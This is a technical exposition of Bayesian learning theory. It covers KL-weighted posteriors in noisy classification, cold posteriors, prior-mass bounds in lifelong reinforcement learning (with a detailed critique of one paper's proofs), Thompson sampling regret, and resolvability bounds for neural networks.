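In binary classification the penalty for a KL weight of 1 can be permanent. Zhu, Ohannessian and Srebro (2026), in *Overfitting and Generalizing with (PAC) Bayesian Prediction in Noisy Binary Classification*, analyse a learner who minimises

n H(L̂(w)) + λ D(wπ‖π)

Here L̂(w), which must be at most ½, is the average training error of predictors drawn from w, and H(p) = −p ln p − (1−p) ln(1−p) is the entropy of a coin of bias p. The first term is the log loss of a model in which a predictor's answers are correct except for random flips at the rate seen in training. At λ = 1 the minimiser is a Bayesian posterior whose noise rate the learner estimates from the data.

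The result compares the learner with any weighting that has true error L* and a bounded KL divergence from the prior. As n grows, the learner's worst-case error tends to

1 − e^(−H(L*)/λ) for λ ≤ 1

For λ > 1 the limit is the solution ℓ < ½ of

−(λ − 1) ln(ℓ^a + (1 − ℓ)^a) = H(L*), with a = λ/(λ − 1)

The upper bound holds for every prior and every data distribution, and the paper constructs problems that come arbitrarily close to it.

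| KL weight λ | Limit when L* = 0.1 | Limit when L* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.278 | 0.394 |
| 2 | 0.166 | 0.269 |
| 5 | 0.122 | 0.224 |
| 10 | 0.110 | 0.212 |

The construction uses infinite strings of bits as inputs, and predictor i reports bit i. Suppose bit 0 matches the label 90% of the time and every other bit 75% of the time, independently given the label. Predictor 0 has prior weight 1/10, and the others' weights fall slightly faster than 1/i. With 10,000 examples, predictor 0 has a fit term of about 3,251 nats and a penalty of 2.3. Among the other predictors, roughly one in e²⁸⁷⁷ matches all the training labels by luck. The first of these has a fit term of zero and a penalty of about 2,893 nats, so at λ = 1 the sum of its fit term and penalty is about 360 nats lower than predictor 0's. More data do not help, because both totals grow in proportion to n. At λ = 2 the penalties double,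 and predictor 0 has the lower total.

For any fixed λ some excess error can remain. It vanishes if λ grows with n, but more slowly than n/ln n. Writing K for the competitor's KL divergence from the prior, Zhu and colleagues bound the expected excess error by a constant times

[1/λ + λ(K + ln n)/n + √((ln n)³/n)]/(1 − 2L*)

The best choice is λ = √(n/(K + ln n)), which makes the excess shrink like 1/√n up to logarithmic factors. For 10,000 examples and K = 2.3 nats, this λ is about 29. If λ grows faster than n, the learner ignores the data and returns to the prior.

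A Bayesian could obtain the same effect with a prior on the noise rate that changes with the sample size, but no fixed prior suffices. The lower bounds also hold for the full Bayesian posterior, which averages over the noise rate, but it is not known whether a growing λ fixes the problem in that case.

### From log loss to classification error

When the truth is in the family, low log loss limits classification error. If a forecaster's divergence from the truth is D and it predicts the label with the higher forecast probability, Pinsker's inequality implies that its error rate exceeds that of the best possible classifier by at most √(2D). This excess tends to zero as D does. Under misspecification, D may never fall below D*, and if D* is 0.2 nats, the bound allows an excess of up to 63 percentage points.

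Log loss can rank models differently from classification accuracy. A model that is right 90% of the time but always assigns 99.99% probability to its predicted label has an expected log loss of 0.92 nats. A model that always gives both labels a probability of ½ has a log loss of 0.69 nats, so a Bayesian learner prefers it, although it cannot tell the labels apart.

Zhu and colleagues' rule avoids that problem because its noise rate adapts to the predictor's errors. Their learner fails because it answers with one predictor drawn from the posterior, the same scheme whose loss SafeBayes measures. In the bit-string example, each bad predictor errs 25% of the time, but their mistakes are independent, so a majority vote of eleven would be wrong only 3.4% of the time, compared with 10% for predictor 0. The weighted average of many bad predictors can therefore have a low log loss.

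### Cold posteriors in neural networks

Bayesian neural networks seem to need the opposite correction, since they often predict better when the posterior is sharper than Bayes' rule prescribes. Researchers usually raise both the likelihood and the prior to the power 1/T, with a temperature T below 1, and call the result a cold posterior. A KL weight λ below 1 sharpens only the likelihood. With a normal prior, a cold posterior is the same as the λ = T posterior under a prior with T times the variance.

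Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin (2026), in *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks*, review the proposed explanations:

- **The likelihood is wrong.** Curators filter and clean image datasets, so the labels are less noisy than the model assumes. If a dataset keeps an image only when three labellers agree, each label carries the evidence of three, which suggests λ = ⅓.
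- **Data augmentation**, the practice of training on altered copies of images, distorts the likelihood. Izmailov and colleagues attributed most of the effect in their experiments to it, but Nabarro and colleagues still found the effect after treating augmentation in a principled way.
- **The prior is wrong.** Fortuin and colleagues found that priors better suited to the network's architecture can weaken the effect.
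- **The posterior is only approximate**, and cooling offsets the error of the approximation.

Odgers, Riegler and colleagues (2026), in *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance*, prove the last explanation for linear regression with a correct model and prior. The mean-field approximation treats the parameters as independent. Suppose two inputs both equal 1 in each of 100 observations, with noise variance 1 and prior variance 1 for each coefficient. The data determine only the sum of the coefficients, whose exact posterior variance is 0.00995. Mean-field inference gives 0.0198, about twice as much, and a temperature of ½ corrects it. With 10,000 identical inputs, scaled so that their squares sum to 1, mean-field inference reduces the variance of the prediction only from the prior's 1 to 0.99, while the exact value is 0.0099.

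Odgers and colleagues show that, averaged over the training inputs, the mean-field variance is never below the exact variance when the prior treats all directions alike. For unfamiliar inputs it can be lower. If the two inputs are 1 and −1, the exact variance is 2 but the mean-field variance is still 0.0198, so cooling makes the forecast even more overconfident.

Cheng and colleagues tested how much the approximation matters. They trained networks on three image datasets (MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10) without augmentation, using seven approximate inference methods, four families of priors and temperatures from 1 down to 10⁻⁷. The choice of prior made little difference. Mean-field methods improved markedly at lower temperatures. Methods that represent the posterior by a set of separate networks changed much less, and often matched or beat ordinary training. Cheng and colleagues recommend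 choosing the inference method first and then tuning the temperature on held-out data. They kept each prior's settings fixed and tuned the methods only lightly, so the results do not show that priors are unimportant.

*Priors Matter* (2025) reports the effect in a different setting, Bayesian deep Q-learning, where a network estimates the value of each action available to an agent. On a set of small video games, with 50 runs per temperature, agents with colder posteriors scored higher. The paper also cites a theorem that, under certain conditions, tempering does not affect predictions once the sample is large, and notes that reinforcement learning begins with very little data.

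## Lifelong reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent's actions affect both the rewards it collects and the data it learns from. A lifelong learner faces a series of related tasks, so it can build the prior for each new task from the earlier ones. *Model-based Lifelong Reinforcement Learning with Bayesian Exploration* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2022) uses resolvability to analyse such an agent. The experiments support the idea that a better prior speeds up learning, but the bound is too loose to explain the results.

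### Tasks with a hidden parameter

A Markov decision process (MDP) describes a single task with a set of states and a set of actions. When the agent takes an action, the task's dynamics assign a probability to each possible next state, and the agent receives a reward between 0 and 1. A discount factor γ below 1 makes later rewards count for less.

Fu and colleagues assume that the tasks differ only in a hidden parameter ω, such as the strength of gravity in a robot simulation. Each task's ω is drawn from a fixed distribution, and the agent observes neither ω nor the distribution. The agent keeps a world-model posterior, which it updates with data from every task, and a task posterior, which it updates with data from only the current task. When a new task begins, the agent uses a copy of the world-model posterior as the task's prior.

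For this to work, the world-model posterior has to describe how tasks vary. The paper's main text updates it by multiplying in each task's likelihood, as if all tasks shared one ω. Taken literally, this rule gives a bad prior for the next task. Suppose each task is a coin, half the coins have bias 0.3 and half 0.7, and the agent has tossed 100 coins 100 times each. The posterior for a single shared bias is then centred near 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.005. If the next coin has bias 0.3, a learner with this prior has an expected regret of about 8 nats over 100 tosses, compared with 1.7 for a uniform prior and at most 0.7 for a prior with half its weight on each bias. The appendix describes the right structure, in which a separate set of parameters represents the distribution of ω across tasks.

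The version for finite MDPs builds on BOSS, a 2009 algorithm by Asmuth and colleagues. The agent draws several models from its posterior, merges them into one MDP in which it can choose whichever model's dynamics look best at each step, and follows the best policy for that MDP. This makes the agent optimistic about poorly understood actions, so it tries them. For each state–action pair, the agent draws models from the world-model posterior until it has visited the pair a set number of times, then draws them from the task posterior.

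### The task posterior as a minimiser

Lemma 4.1 of the paper applies the earlier result, that the posterior minimises KL-regularised regret, to one task with λ = 1. The data are the next states and rewards, given the agent's history and its chosen actions. The result still holds when the agent chooses its own actions, because the probability of each choice depends only on the agent's history, so it is the same under every model and cancels.

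The conclusion is correct, but the proof contains an error. To write down the posterior, Fu and colleagues divide each model's likelihood by the prior average of the likelihoods, as Bayes' rule requires. In the next line they replace that average, which is the Bayes mixture's probability of the data, with the probability of the data under the true dynamics. The two probabilities generally differ. For ten tosses of a fair coin with seven heads and a uniform prior on the probability of heads, the average is 0.78 times the true probability, so the resulting "posterior" integrates to 0.78 instead of 1.

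The substitution leads Fu and colleagues to a minimum of zero. The actual minimum is the mixture's regret against the truth (Zhang's Proposition 5.1), which is 0.25 nats for those ten tosses. If it were always zero, the agent would lose nothing by not knowing the task, and a better prior could not help. The mistake does not affect the rest of the analysis, which uses the resolvability, because they define that correctly.

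### A radius that never shrinks

The paper measures the quality of the prior with a prior-mass radius:

d = inf{d : d ≥ −ln π(B_d)}

where B_d is again the set of models whose KL divergence from the truth is at most d. Zhang's critical prior-mass radius has the same form but multiplies the logarithm by λ/n. Fu and colleagues drop that factor on purpose, so that the radius depends only on the prior and the truth. Setting ε = d in the prior-mass bound at λ = 1 gives

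r(1, n) ≤ d + d/n = ((n + 1)/n) d

This inequality is valid, but its right side falls only from 2d at n = 1 toward d as n grows. For a fair coin and a uniform prior, the condition on d becomes e^(−2d) ≤ ½, so the smallest d is (ln 2)/2 ≈ 0.35. With this radius, every coin with a bias between 0.15 and 0.85 counts as near the truth.

| Tosses n | Resolvability r(1, n) | Bound from d | Bound from Zhang's radius |
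|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 100 | 0.021 | 0.35 | 0.034 |
| 1,000 | 0.0032 | 0.35 | 0.0053 |
| 10,000 | 0.00044 | 0.35 | 0.00072 |

The two radii are equal at n = 1. As n grows, only Zhang's radius shrinks, and its bound stays within a factor of about two of the resolvability. The bound from d is a hundred times too large after a thousand tosses.

### How many samples the bound requires

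The agent needs a task posterior that is accurate for each state–action pair. Fu and colleagues ask how many independent transitions from one pair are enough to ensure, with probability at least 1 − δ over the data, that at least 1 − ρ of the posterior weight lies on models within ε of the truth. Here the distance is the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted and true probabilities. Their Lemma 4.3 gives the order of the number of samples as

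(d + ln(1/ρ))/(ε²δ − d)

The formula is meaningful only if d is below ε²δ, up to constants. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that limit is 0.0005. The definition of d then requires at least e^(−0.0005), or 99.95%, of the prior weight to lie within a KL divergence of 0.0005 from the truth.

Such a prior leaves the agent little to learn. By Pinsker's inequality, a model within 0.0005 nats of the truth is at a distance of at most 0.032 from it, about a third of the allowed 0.1. The prior therefore already puts 99.95% of its weight within the distance the lemma allows, and the agent needs data only if ρ is smaller than 0.0005.

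The uniform prior on a coin's bias fails the condition by a factor of about 700. The underlying concentration result (Proposition 4.2) then limits only the weight of models for which half the squared distance exceeds 111. Half the squared distance is never more than 2, so the result covers no models, however many times the coin is tossed.

Substituting Zhang's radius fixes the problem because the guarantee now improves with n. For the same coin with ε = 0.1 and δ = ρ = 0.05, the proposition then requires about 1.3 million tosses. A direct calculation shows that about 1,300 are enough, so the constants are still very loose, partly because Markov's inequality multiplies the radius by 1/δ = 20.

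The proof of Proposition 4.2 also has a gap. It applies Zhang's theorem to the posterior's average KL divergence from the truth, which can be infinite, but the theorem bounds a Rényi divergence. The proposition still holds, because a version of Pinsker's inequality for the Rényi divergence leads to the same final statement.

Lemma 4.3 also leaves out the upper-bracketing radius, which accounts for the number of distinguishable models. This term is needed for the ordinary posterior, where λ = 1. The lemma assumes only that the radius tends to zero, but it is not zero for a finite sample. For a normal mean with a uniform prior and a thousand observations, the best upper limit on the radius from evenly sized groups of models is 0.0027, five times ε²δ.

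#### From one pair to a whole task

Proposition 4.4 combines the lemma with the theory behind BOSS. With high probability, the agent behaves nearly optimally in all but about

S²A²d/(δε³(1 − γ)⁶)

steps, ignoring logarithms, where S and A are the numbers of states and actions. Fu and colleagues read this as saying that the sample complexity falls in proportion to d.

Their lemma does not support that reading. The expression above keeps d from the numerator (d + ln(1/ρ)) and treats ln(1/ρ) as a negligible logarithm, but the lemma applies only when d is tiny, which makes ln(1/ρ) by far the larger term. Even when d = 0, meaning the prior matches the truth exactly, the formula for one pair gives ln(1/ρ)/(ε²δ), or about 6,000 samples at ρ = 0.05. Within the lemma's range, a smaller d reduces the sample count only by making the denominator larger.

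The condition on d also becomes much stricter for a whole task, because the proposition sets the accuracy for each state-action pair to ε(1 − γ)² and the failure probability to δ/(SA). With ten states, four actions, ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and γ = 0.95, the discount factor in the paper's small experiments, d must be below about 8 × 10⁻¹¹.

### Forty tosses or seventy-eight

The paper's appendix contains a cleaner test of the idea that a good prior reduces the data needed. The test uses a fair coin and a Beta prior with parameters (n₁, n₂), which act like n₁ heads and n₂ tails seen beforehand and always add up to 10. Fu and colleagues calculate the smallest number of tosses after which the posterior puts, on average over the data, at least 70% of its probability on biases between 0.4 and 0.6. The last column below gives the radius d for each prior.

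| Prior (n₁, n₂) | Tosses needed | Radius d |
|---|---|---|
| (5, 5) | 40 | 0.13 |
| (8, 2) | 58 | 0.40 |
| (9, 1) | 68 | 0.67 |
| (10, 0) | 78 | infinite |

The better the prior, the fewer tosses the learner needs. The radius d ranks the priors correctly, but the number of tosses is far from proportional to it. Between the first and third rows, d grows fivefold while the number of tosses rises by 70%. The (10, 0) prior is the limit of priors that put all their weight on a coin that always lands heads. It gives no weight to any neighbourhood of the fair coin, yet a single tail makes the posterior usable, and 78 tosses are enough to overcome the prior's ten imaginary heads.

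None of these priors satisfies the condition of Lemma 4.3. In the lemma's units the target is ε = 0.2, which with δ = 0.3 gives a limit of 0.012, a tenth of the radius for the best prior in the table. The table therefore supports the intuition behind the theory but gives no evidence for the bound.

### Experiments with simulated robots

For tasks with continuous states, Fu and colleagues replace the exact posteriors with Bayesian neural networks, which have a normal distribution over each weight instead of a single value. Their algorithm, VBLRL, trains one such network as the world model and starts each new task with a copy of it. To choose an action, the agent draws network weights from the task posterior, simulates many action sequences and takes the first action of the best ones.

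The main experiments use three robots in the MuJoCo physics simulator, called HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker. Across tasks, either gravity or the size and mass of the body parts varies between half and one and a half times its normal value. There are 40 tasks for each HalfCheetah family and 20 for each of the others. VBLRL has four competitors:

- a single-task learner with the same network and planner, which starts every task from scratch
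- T-HiP-MDP, which trains one model for all tasks
- LPG-FTW, which learns policies directly, without a model of the dynamics
- EWC, which trains a single policy and penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks

LPG-FTW and EWC learn more slowly from the same data, so they received twice as many samples. The table gives the average reward at the end of training on each task, with one standard deviation over three random seeds.

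| Tasks | VBLRL | Single-task | T-HiP-MDP | LPG-FTW | EWC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, gravity | 227 ± 27 | −40 ± 11 | 170 ± 40 | −29 ± 11 | −3,441 ± 1,008 |
| HalfCheetah, body | 174 ± 78 | −59 ± 33 | 87 ± 9 | −218 ± 43 | −5,455 ± 2,146 |
| Hopper, gravity | 333 ± 24 | 20 ± 2 | 286 ± 41 | 352 ± 25 | 345 ± 40 |
| Hopper, body | 296 ± 11 | 21 ± 3 | 228 ± 42 | 286 ± 78 | 139 ± 46 |
| Walker, gravity | 334 ± 27 | 210 ± 39 | 269 ± 36 | 166 ± 45 | 182 ± 97 |
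| Walker, body | 311 ± 16 | 196 ± 22 | 267 ± 27 | 166 ± 2 | 207 ± 41 |

VBLRL came first in five of the six families. On Hopper with varying gravity, LPG-FTW and EWC both did better, and they started each task ahead, with 306 and 307 points against 268. On Hopper with varying body parts, LPG-FTW started ahead, with 256 points against 193, but VBLRL overtook it during training. On both Hopper families, the differences at the end of training are within one standard deviation, and three seeds are too few to tell which method is better. With twice the data, the policy learners also did much better than VBLRL on single Hopper tasks, so the comparison reflects the quality of the underlying learner as well as the quality of transfer.

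The comparison with the single-task learner is the most informative, because the two differ mainly in the prior. At the start of a task, VBLRL was ahead by 174 to 249 points in every task family. This is good evidence that knowledge from earlier tasks speeds up learning, but weaker evidence for the Bayesian explanation, since copying a trained network into a new task helps ordinary networks too. Fu and colleagues found that an ordinary network worked fine as the task model in the Hopper and Walker tasks, but that the Bayesian network adapted faster on a robot-arm task.

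VBLRL can also improve on old tasks. When the agent returns to a task, it uses either the task model or the world model, whichever makes predictions that vary less across draws of the weights. In all six families, scores on earlier tasks were then 5 to 31 points higher than at the end of training on those tasks. On Hopper, this moved VBLRL ahead of LPG-FTW, with 361 against 347 for gravity and 317 against 282 for body parts.

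The robot-arm tasks come from the Meta-World benchmark. VBLRL collected more reward than its competitors on two sets of reaching tasks. It did about as well as LPG-FTW on a sequence of 10 different skills, such as pushing an object or closing a drawer, and clearly better on a sequence of 50. Fu and colleagues attribute the larger advantage on the longer sequence to a world model that improves with more tasks, but the two sequences also contain different skills.

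In the experiment closest to the theory, an agent searches four rooms for an object in each of 300 small grid-world houses. BOSS with a learned prior found objects sooner than BOSS with a fixed prior, though the fixed-prior version eventually reached the best policy. None of the experiments measures d or counts the samples needed for a given accuracy, so none tests the bound.

#### What a KL weight of 0.0001 means

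The training loss in the paper is the KL divergence from the prior plus the log loss, which corresponds to λ = 1. However, the paper's list of settings gives the KL term a weight of 0.0001. The λ this implies depends on whether the training code sums or averages the log loss over the data.

If the log loss is a sum over all transitions, then λ = 0.0001, so the data would count ten thousand times and the prior would have almost no influence except as a starting point for training. If it is an average over n transitions, multiplying the loss by n shows that λ = 0.0001n. A HalfCheetah task has 100 iterations of 100 steps, so λ rises from 0.01 after the first iteration to 1 at the end. Hopper and Walker tasks have 40,000 steps and end at λ = 4. The world model, which trains on 400,000 transitions by the end of a HalfCheetah sequence, reaches λ = 40.

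Under either reading, the agent gives its first observations far more weight than Bayes' rule does, at the stage when a prior should matter most. Fu and colleagues report that the task model overfitted in the first few episodes of each task, so they used the world model for predictions until they had enough data. The low KL weight may be one cause of this overfitting.

### Acting on a posterior

In reinforcement learning, regret usually means the reward an agent loses by not following the best policy from the start. This regret can be large even when the log-loss regret is small, because an agent can predict well and still collect little reward.

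Thompson sampling, the simplest form of posterior sampling, draws one model from the posterior and acts as if it were true. Suppose slot machine A always pays 0.5. Machine B pays the same amount every time, either 0 or 1, and the prior gives the value 1 a probability of 0.001. If B pays 1, the agent tries it with probability 0.001 per round and learns nothing about B from playing A. It takes about 1,000 rounds on average to try B and loses about 500 in reward by then. Its total log loss on the payouts it sees is ln 1000, or 6.9 nats. The lost reward grows with one over the prior weight, but the log-loss regret grows only with the logarithm of that quantity.

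Feel-good Thompson sampling, which Zhang introduced in 2022, gives extra posterior weight to models that predict a high maximum reward. In the example, a bonus of 0.1 per unit of predicted reward multiplies the odds in favour of the optimistic model by e^0.05 each round. The odds become even after 138 rounds, and the number of rounds needed grows only with the logarithm of one over that model's prior weight.

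*High-Probability Regret Bounds for Feel-Good Thompson Sampling* (Li, Zhao and Gu, 2026) proves bounds of this kind for contextual bandits, in which the agent sees some information, chooses an action and receives a reward, and the action has no later consequences. The bounds contain the term ln(1/π(F)), where π(F) is the prior probability of the set F of reward functions within 1/T of the truth everywhere, and T is the number of rounds. Like Zhang's critical radius, F shrinks as the data grow. For rewards that are linear in k parameters, with a uniform prior on a ball, the term is at most k ln(2T), or 99 nats for ten parameters and 10,000 rounds. The regret bound then grows like k√T up to logarithms.

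Li and colleagues also avoid the factor of 1/δ that weakens the lifelong bound. They apply Markov's inequality to the exponential of the loss instead of the loss, which makes the penalty for a high-probability guarantee proportional to ln(1/δ). At δ = 0.05, ln(1/δ) is about 3, while 1/δ is 20.

In tasks with many steps, an error in the model's dynamics also distorts the estimated value of every earlier action. *Model-based RL with Optimistic Posterior Sampling* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) treats this case with a similar bonus. The argument again measures error in Hellinger distance, which is always finite. A "decoupling coefficient" converts the model's prediction error on the states the agent visits into lost reward. This coefficient is small for several standard classes of MDP, such as those with linear structure.

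Other recent results differ in what they require of the prior. For bandits, *BFTS* (2026) requires only that the prior put weight on functions close to the truth in average squared error, which is weaker than requiring closeness everywhere. *Frequentist Regret Analysis of Gaussian Process Thompson Sampling via Fractional Posteriors* (2026) combines a prior-mass condition with a tempered posterior. If ε_t is the distance from the truth at which the posterior concentrates after t rounds, its KL weight must exceed tε_t². For a curve with smoothness β = 1 and ε_t² = t^(−2/3), this threshold is about 22 after 10,000 rounds.

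An agent can also explore by adding noise to its actions. *The Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning* (Muehlebach, He and Jordan, 2025) studies an agent that controls a physical system and cannot restart it. The agent has m candidate models, draws one from the posterior every few steps, and adds random disturbances so that the data keep distinguishing the models. If one candidate is true and the others are clearly different from it, the regret grows like ln N + ln m, where N is the number of steps. The same ln m term appears in the regret bound for a Bayes mixture of m equally weighted models.

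### Priors learned from earlier tasks

When each task is a random draw from the agent's prior, posterior sampling needs no prior-mass condition. *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning* (Goo and Hong, 2026) proves this for tasks with S states, A actions and K episodes of H steps. For every prior, the regret averaged over that prior is at most of order √(SAH³K), up to logarithms and lower-order terms. No algorithm can do better in the worst case over priors. In the slot-machine example, the average regret is at most 1, because the agent loses 500 only when B pays 1, which has probability 0.001.

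*Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) points out that an average of this kind still allows poor results on individual tasks. This guarantee suits a lifelong learner, which meets many tasks from one distribution. But it assumes that the agent's prior is that distribution, and it is the same for every prior, so it does not reflect how much earlier tasks help.

Zhou, Chen and Chen (2025), in *Prior-Aligned Meta-RL*, measure how much earlier tasks help an agent learn. They assume that the value of each action under the best policy is linear in some parameters, and that each task draws these parameters from a shared normal distribution. The agent estimates the mean of that distribution from earlier tasks, uses the estimate as its prior, and is compared on reward with an agent that knows the true distribution. If the covariance is known and tasks have a horizon of H steps, the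 agent's guarantee becomes better than that of an agent with a generic prior after about H² tasks, ignoring constants and logarithms, which is 100 tasks when H is 10.

If the agent must also estimate the covariance, the threshold rises to N²H² tasks, where N is the number of episodes per task. With 100 episodes of ten steps, that is a million tasks. The proof shows a benefit once the number of tasks reaches these thresholds. In a simulated recommendation system, the learned prior helped after a brief exploration phase. Zhou and colleagues also widen the estimated covariance, because a learned prior that is too narrow, like the pooled coin posterior with a standard deviation of 0.005, can rule out the next task.

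The benefit of earlier tasks also depends on how much the tasks differ. *Bayesian transfer for offline Q-learning with multi-task Gaussian processes* (2026) considers an agent that learns from recorded data from a target task and related tasks. If every task has some variation that the others do not share, more data from the other tasks can reduce the error by a constant factor, but the rate at which the error shrinks still depends on the amount of data from the target task.

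## Neural networks as Bayesian learners

A learner can put a prior on a neural network's weights and update it on one data set, as the lifelong agent did approximately. A network trained by log loss on sequences from many tasks can also behave like a Bayesian learner, even if nobody has chosen a prior over its weights, because its forecasts approach those of a Bayes mixture over the tasks. Resolvability bounds the regret in both cases. The prior mass near the truth depends on how many weight settings give the same function in the first case, and on how often similar tasks came up in training in the second.

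### Many weight settings for one function

Swapping two hidden neurons, along with their connections, leaves a network's function unchanged. If the activation function is odd, like tanh, flipping the sign of every weight into and out of a neuron also leaves it unchanged. A network with ten hidden neurons therefore has 10! × 2¹⁰, or about 3.7 billion, copies of a typical weight setting. If the prior treats all copies alike, their neighbourhoods together have 3.7 billion times the prior probability of one copy's neighbourhood, and counting them all lowers the bound on total regret by 22 nats at every sample size.

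Other redundancies are continuous and matter more. If a neuron's output weight is zero, its input weights have no effect, so every value of them gives the same function. The settings that match the truth then form a line or a surface instead of a few isolated points, and the prior weight near the truth shrinks more slowly as the neighbourhood gets smaller. Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory measures this effect. For small ε,

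π(B_ε) ≈ c ε^κ (ln(1/ε))^(m−1)

where c is a constant, κ is the learning coefficient and the whole number m ≥ 1 is its multiplicity. (Watanabe writes λ for the learning coefficient, but λ is the KL weight here.)

The learning coefficient κ is at most d/2 for a model with d weights if the prior density is positive at some setting θ₀ that matches the truth. In a smooth model, B_ε then contains a ball around θ₀ whose prior weight is proportional to ε^(d/2), as in the earlier smooth families. κ equals d/2 in a regular family, such as the coins, but can be far smaller in a network.

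Setting ε = κ/n in the prior-mass bound at λ = 1 gives

n × r(1, n) ≤ κ ln n − (m − 1) ln ln n + constant

which replaces the d/2 of the (d/2) ln n law with κ. Watanabe's theory gives the same growth for the mixture's actual regret, and an expected divergence of about κ/n for the next forecast.

### A product of two weights

Take a "network" with two weights in series, a and b, which forecasts that each observation is normal with mean ab and variance 1. The true mean is zero, and the prior makes the weights independent and uniform between −1 and 1. The KL divergence from the truth is (ab)²/2, which is zero whenever a = 0 or b = 0. The prior probability that |ab| is at most s is s(1 + ln(1/s)), so

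π(B_ε) = √(2ε) (1 + ½ ln(1/(2ε)))

The learning coefficient is therefore ½, with multiplicity 2, although d/2 is 1. Under the prior, |ab| has density ln(1/u) at each u between 0 and 1. For large n, the closed form of the resolvability becomes

n × r(1, n) ≈ ½ ln(2n/π) − ln(½ ln n + 0.635)

The table compares this total with those of two regular models whose true means are also zero. One has a single unknown mean with a uniform prior between −1 and 1. In the other, each observation is a pair of numbers with separate unknown means.

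| n | Product ab | One mean | Two means |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.82 | 3.23 | 6.46 |
| 10,000 | 2.72 | 4.38 | 8.76 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.66 | 6.68 | 13.36 |

The two-weight model has a lower total than the one-mean model because multiplying the weights creates a prior on ab that favours small values. This prior does worse for other true means. If the true mean is 0.9, the prior density of ab at that value is only 0.053, compared with 0.5 under a uniform prior on the mean. The learning coefficient is still ½, but the total at n = 1,000 is about 5.5 nats.

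The saving is larger for neurons with many inputs. Suppose a network has K hidden neurons whose outputs lie between −1 and 1, the output weights have uniform priors between −1 and 1, and the noise has variance 1. If the true function is zero, every setting whose output weights are all smaller than √(2ε)/K in absolute value has a divergence of at most ε, whatever the input weights are. These settings have prior weight (√(2ε)/K)^K, so κ is at most K/2. Choosing ε = K/(2n) gives

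n × r(1, n) ≤ K/2 + (K/2) ln(nK)

With ten neurons, 100 inputs and 10,000 observations, the bound is 63 nats. The (d/2) ln n formula would give about 4,650 nats for the network's 1,010 weights.

The same reasoning applies when the truth is a smaller network. Each neuron needed to represent the truth adds at most half its number of weights to κ, and each surplus neuron adds at most ½. If two of the ten neurons suffice, κ is at most 105, compared with a d/2 of 505. A Bayesian learner therefore has low total regret on simple functions even if its network could represent complicated ones. These bounds apply to the regret of the forecasts. The ordinary posterior is guaranteed to concentrate near the truth only under the size conditions discussed earlier or with a λ above 1.

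### A resolvability bound for wide networks

The learning coefficient describes a fixed network as n grows. Many networks have more weights than observations, so a useful bound has to measure the prior mass at the actual sample size. McDonald and Barron (2024), in *Rapid Bayesian Computation and Estimation for Neural Networks via Mixture Distributions*, do this for networks with one hidden layer:

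f(x) = Σ_k c_k ψ(w_k · x)

The network has K neurons and d inputs between −1 and 1, so it has Kd input weights. McDonald and Barron fix each output weight c_k at V/K or −V/K and require the absolute values of each neuron's input weights to sum to at most 1. The activation function ψ must be smooth. This allows tanh but excludes the common ReLU function, which leaves positive inputs unchanged and sets negative ones to zero.

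Their prior allows only weights that are multiples of 1/M and makes all allowed settings equally likely. Choosing a neuron's weights amounts to distributing M units over 2d + 1 places, with a positive and a negative place for each input and one place for unused units. The whole network has at most (2d + 1)^(MK) settings, so the penalty for each is at most MK ln(2d + 1). The penalty grows only with the logarithm of the number of inputs, because at most M of a neuron's d weights can differ from zero.

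The prior must also contain a network that fits well. McDonald and Barron assume that the target function is V times a weighted average of neurons and sign-flipped neurons, possibly infinitely many. If K neurons are drawn at random according to those weights, V times their average has an expected squared error of at most V²/K, so at least one choice of K neurons has an error no larger than that. Rounding the neurons' own weights to the grid adds at most 20V²/M.

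Now apply the prior-mass bound to this single network. If the noise is normal with known variance σ², the averaged forecast has an expected KL divergence from the truth of at most

MK ln(2d + 2)/(n + 1) + (V²/σ²)(1/K + 20/M)

The best K and M both grow like the cube root of n/ln d, and the bound shrinks like the cube root of (ln d)/n. With a million inputs, a million observations and V = σ = 1, the best values are K ≈ 15 and M ≈ 302. Although the network has 15 million weights, the bound is 0.20 nats per observation. Its penalty term totals about 66,000 nats, while the (d/2) ln n formula, with d as the number of weights, would give about 100 million. The guarantee is still weak, because always predicting a mean of zero gives a divergence of at most 0.5 nats per observation, and the bound falls below that only after about 63,000 observations.

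For squared error, McDonald and Barron make no assumption about the shape of the noise. Their posterior uses a gain β, the inverse of its assumed noise variance, which corresponds to a KL weight of λ = 1/(βσ²). The squared-error regret is at most the log-loss regret divided by β, plus a multiple of β. Balancing these two terms makes β shrink like n^(-1/4), so λ grows like n^(1/4). If the data are independent and their mean function is in the class, the mean squared error then falls like ((ln d)/n)^(1/4).

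For arbitrary sequences, the regret falls at the same rate if the target function generates the outputs without noise. With noise, the bound has an extra term that falls only like the eighth root. The weights that minimise the squared error on the data would give a faster rate, the square root of (ln d)/n, but no known algorithm finds them in polynomial time.

### When the posterior can be sampled

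A Bayesian learner averages over the posterior instead of searching for the best weights, so it needs to sample from it. The posterior of a network usually has many peaks, and standard samplers can get stuck on one. McDonald and Barron avoid this by adding a random variable for each pair of observation and neuron, equal to w_k · x_i plus normal noise. Conditioning on these variables adds a quadratic term to the log density of the weights. With the right noise level, this term cancels the upward curvature from the activation function, so the conditional density is log-concave and has no separate peaks. The sampler draws the extra variables, then the weights given them.

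The extra variables must also have a log-concave distribution. McDonald and Barron prove this under a uniform prior on continuous weights if the number of weights Kd exceeds a constant times (βn)² ln(βn). *Computation and Estimation for Neural Networks via Log-Concave Coupling* (McDonald, 2025) drops the logarithm. With 10,000 observations, the condition then requires 100 million weights times the constant at β = 1, but only a million times the constant at β = 0.1, so a larger KL weight (smaller β) makes sampling easier. Unlike the usual (d/2) ln n accounting, this condition favours networks with many weights.

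The theory is still incomplete because the regret bounds apply to the grid prior and the sampling result applies to the continuous prior. McDonald tries to connect them by drawing a random grid setting whose average equals a given continuous setting. The error under the continuous prior would fall like the sixth root of 1/n, up to logarithmic factors, if a certain concentration inequality held. But the inequality does not apply at the values of β and M that the argument needs, and the best error bound he can prove does not shrink as n grows.

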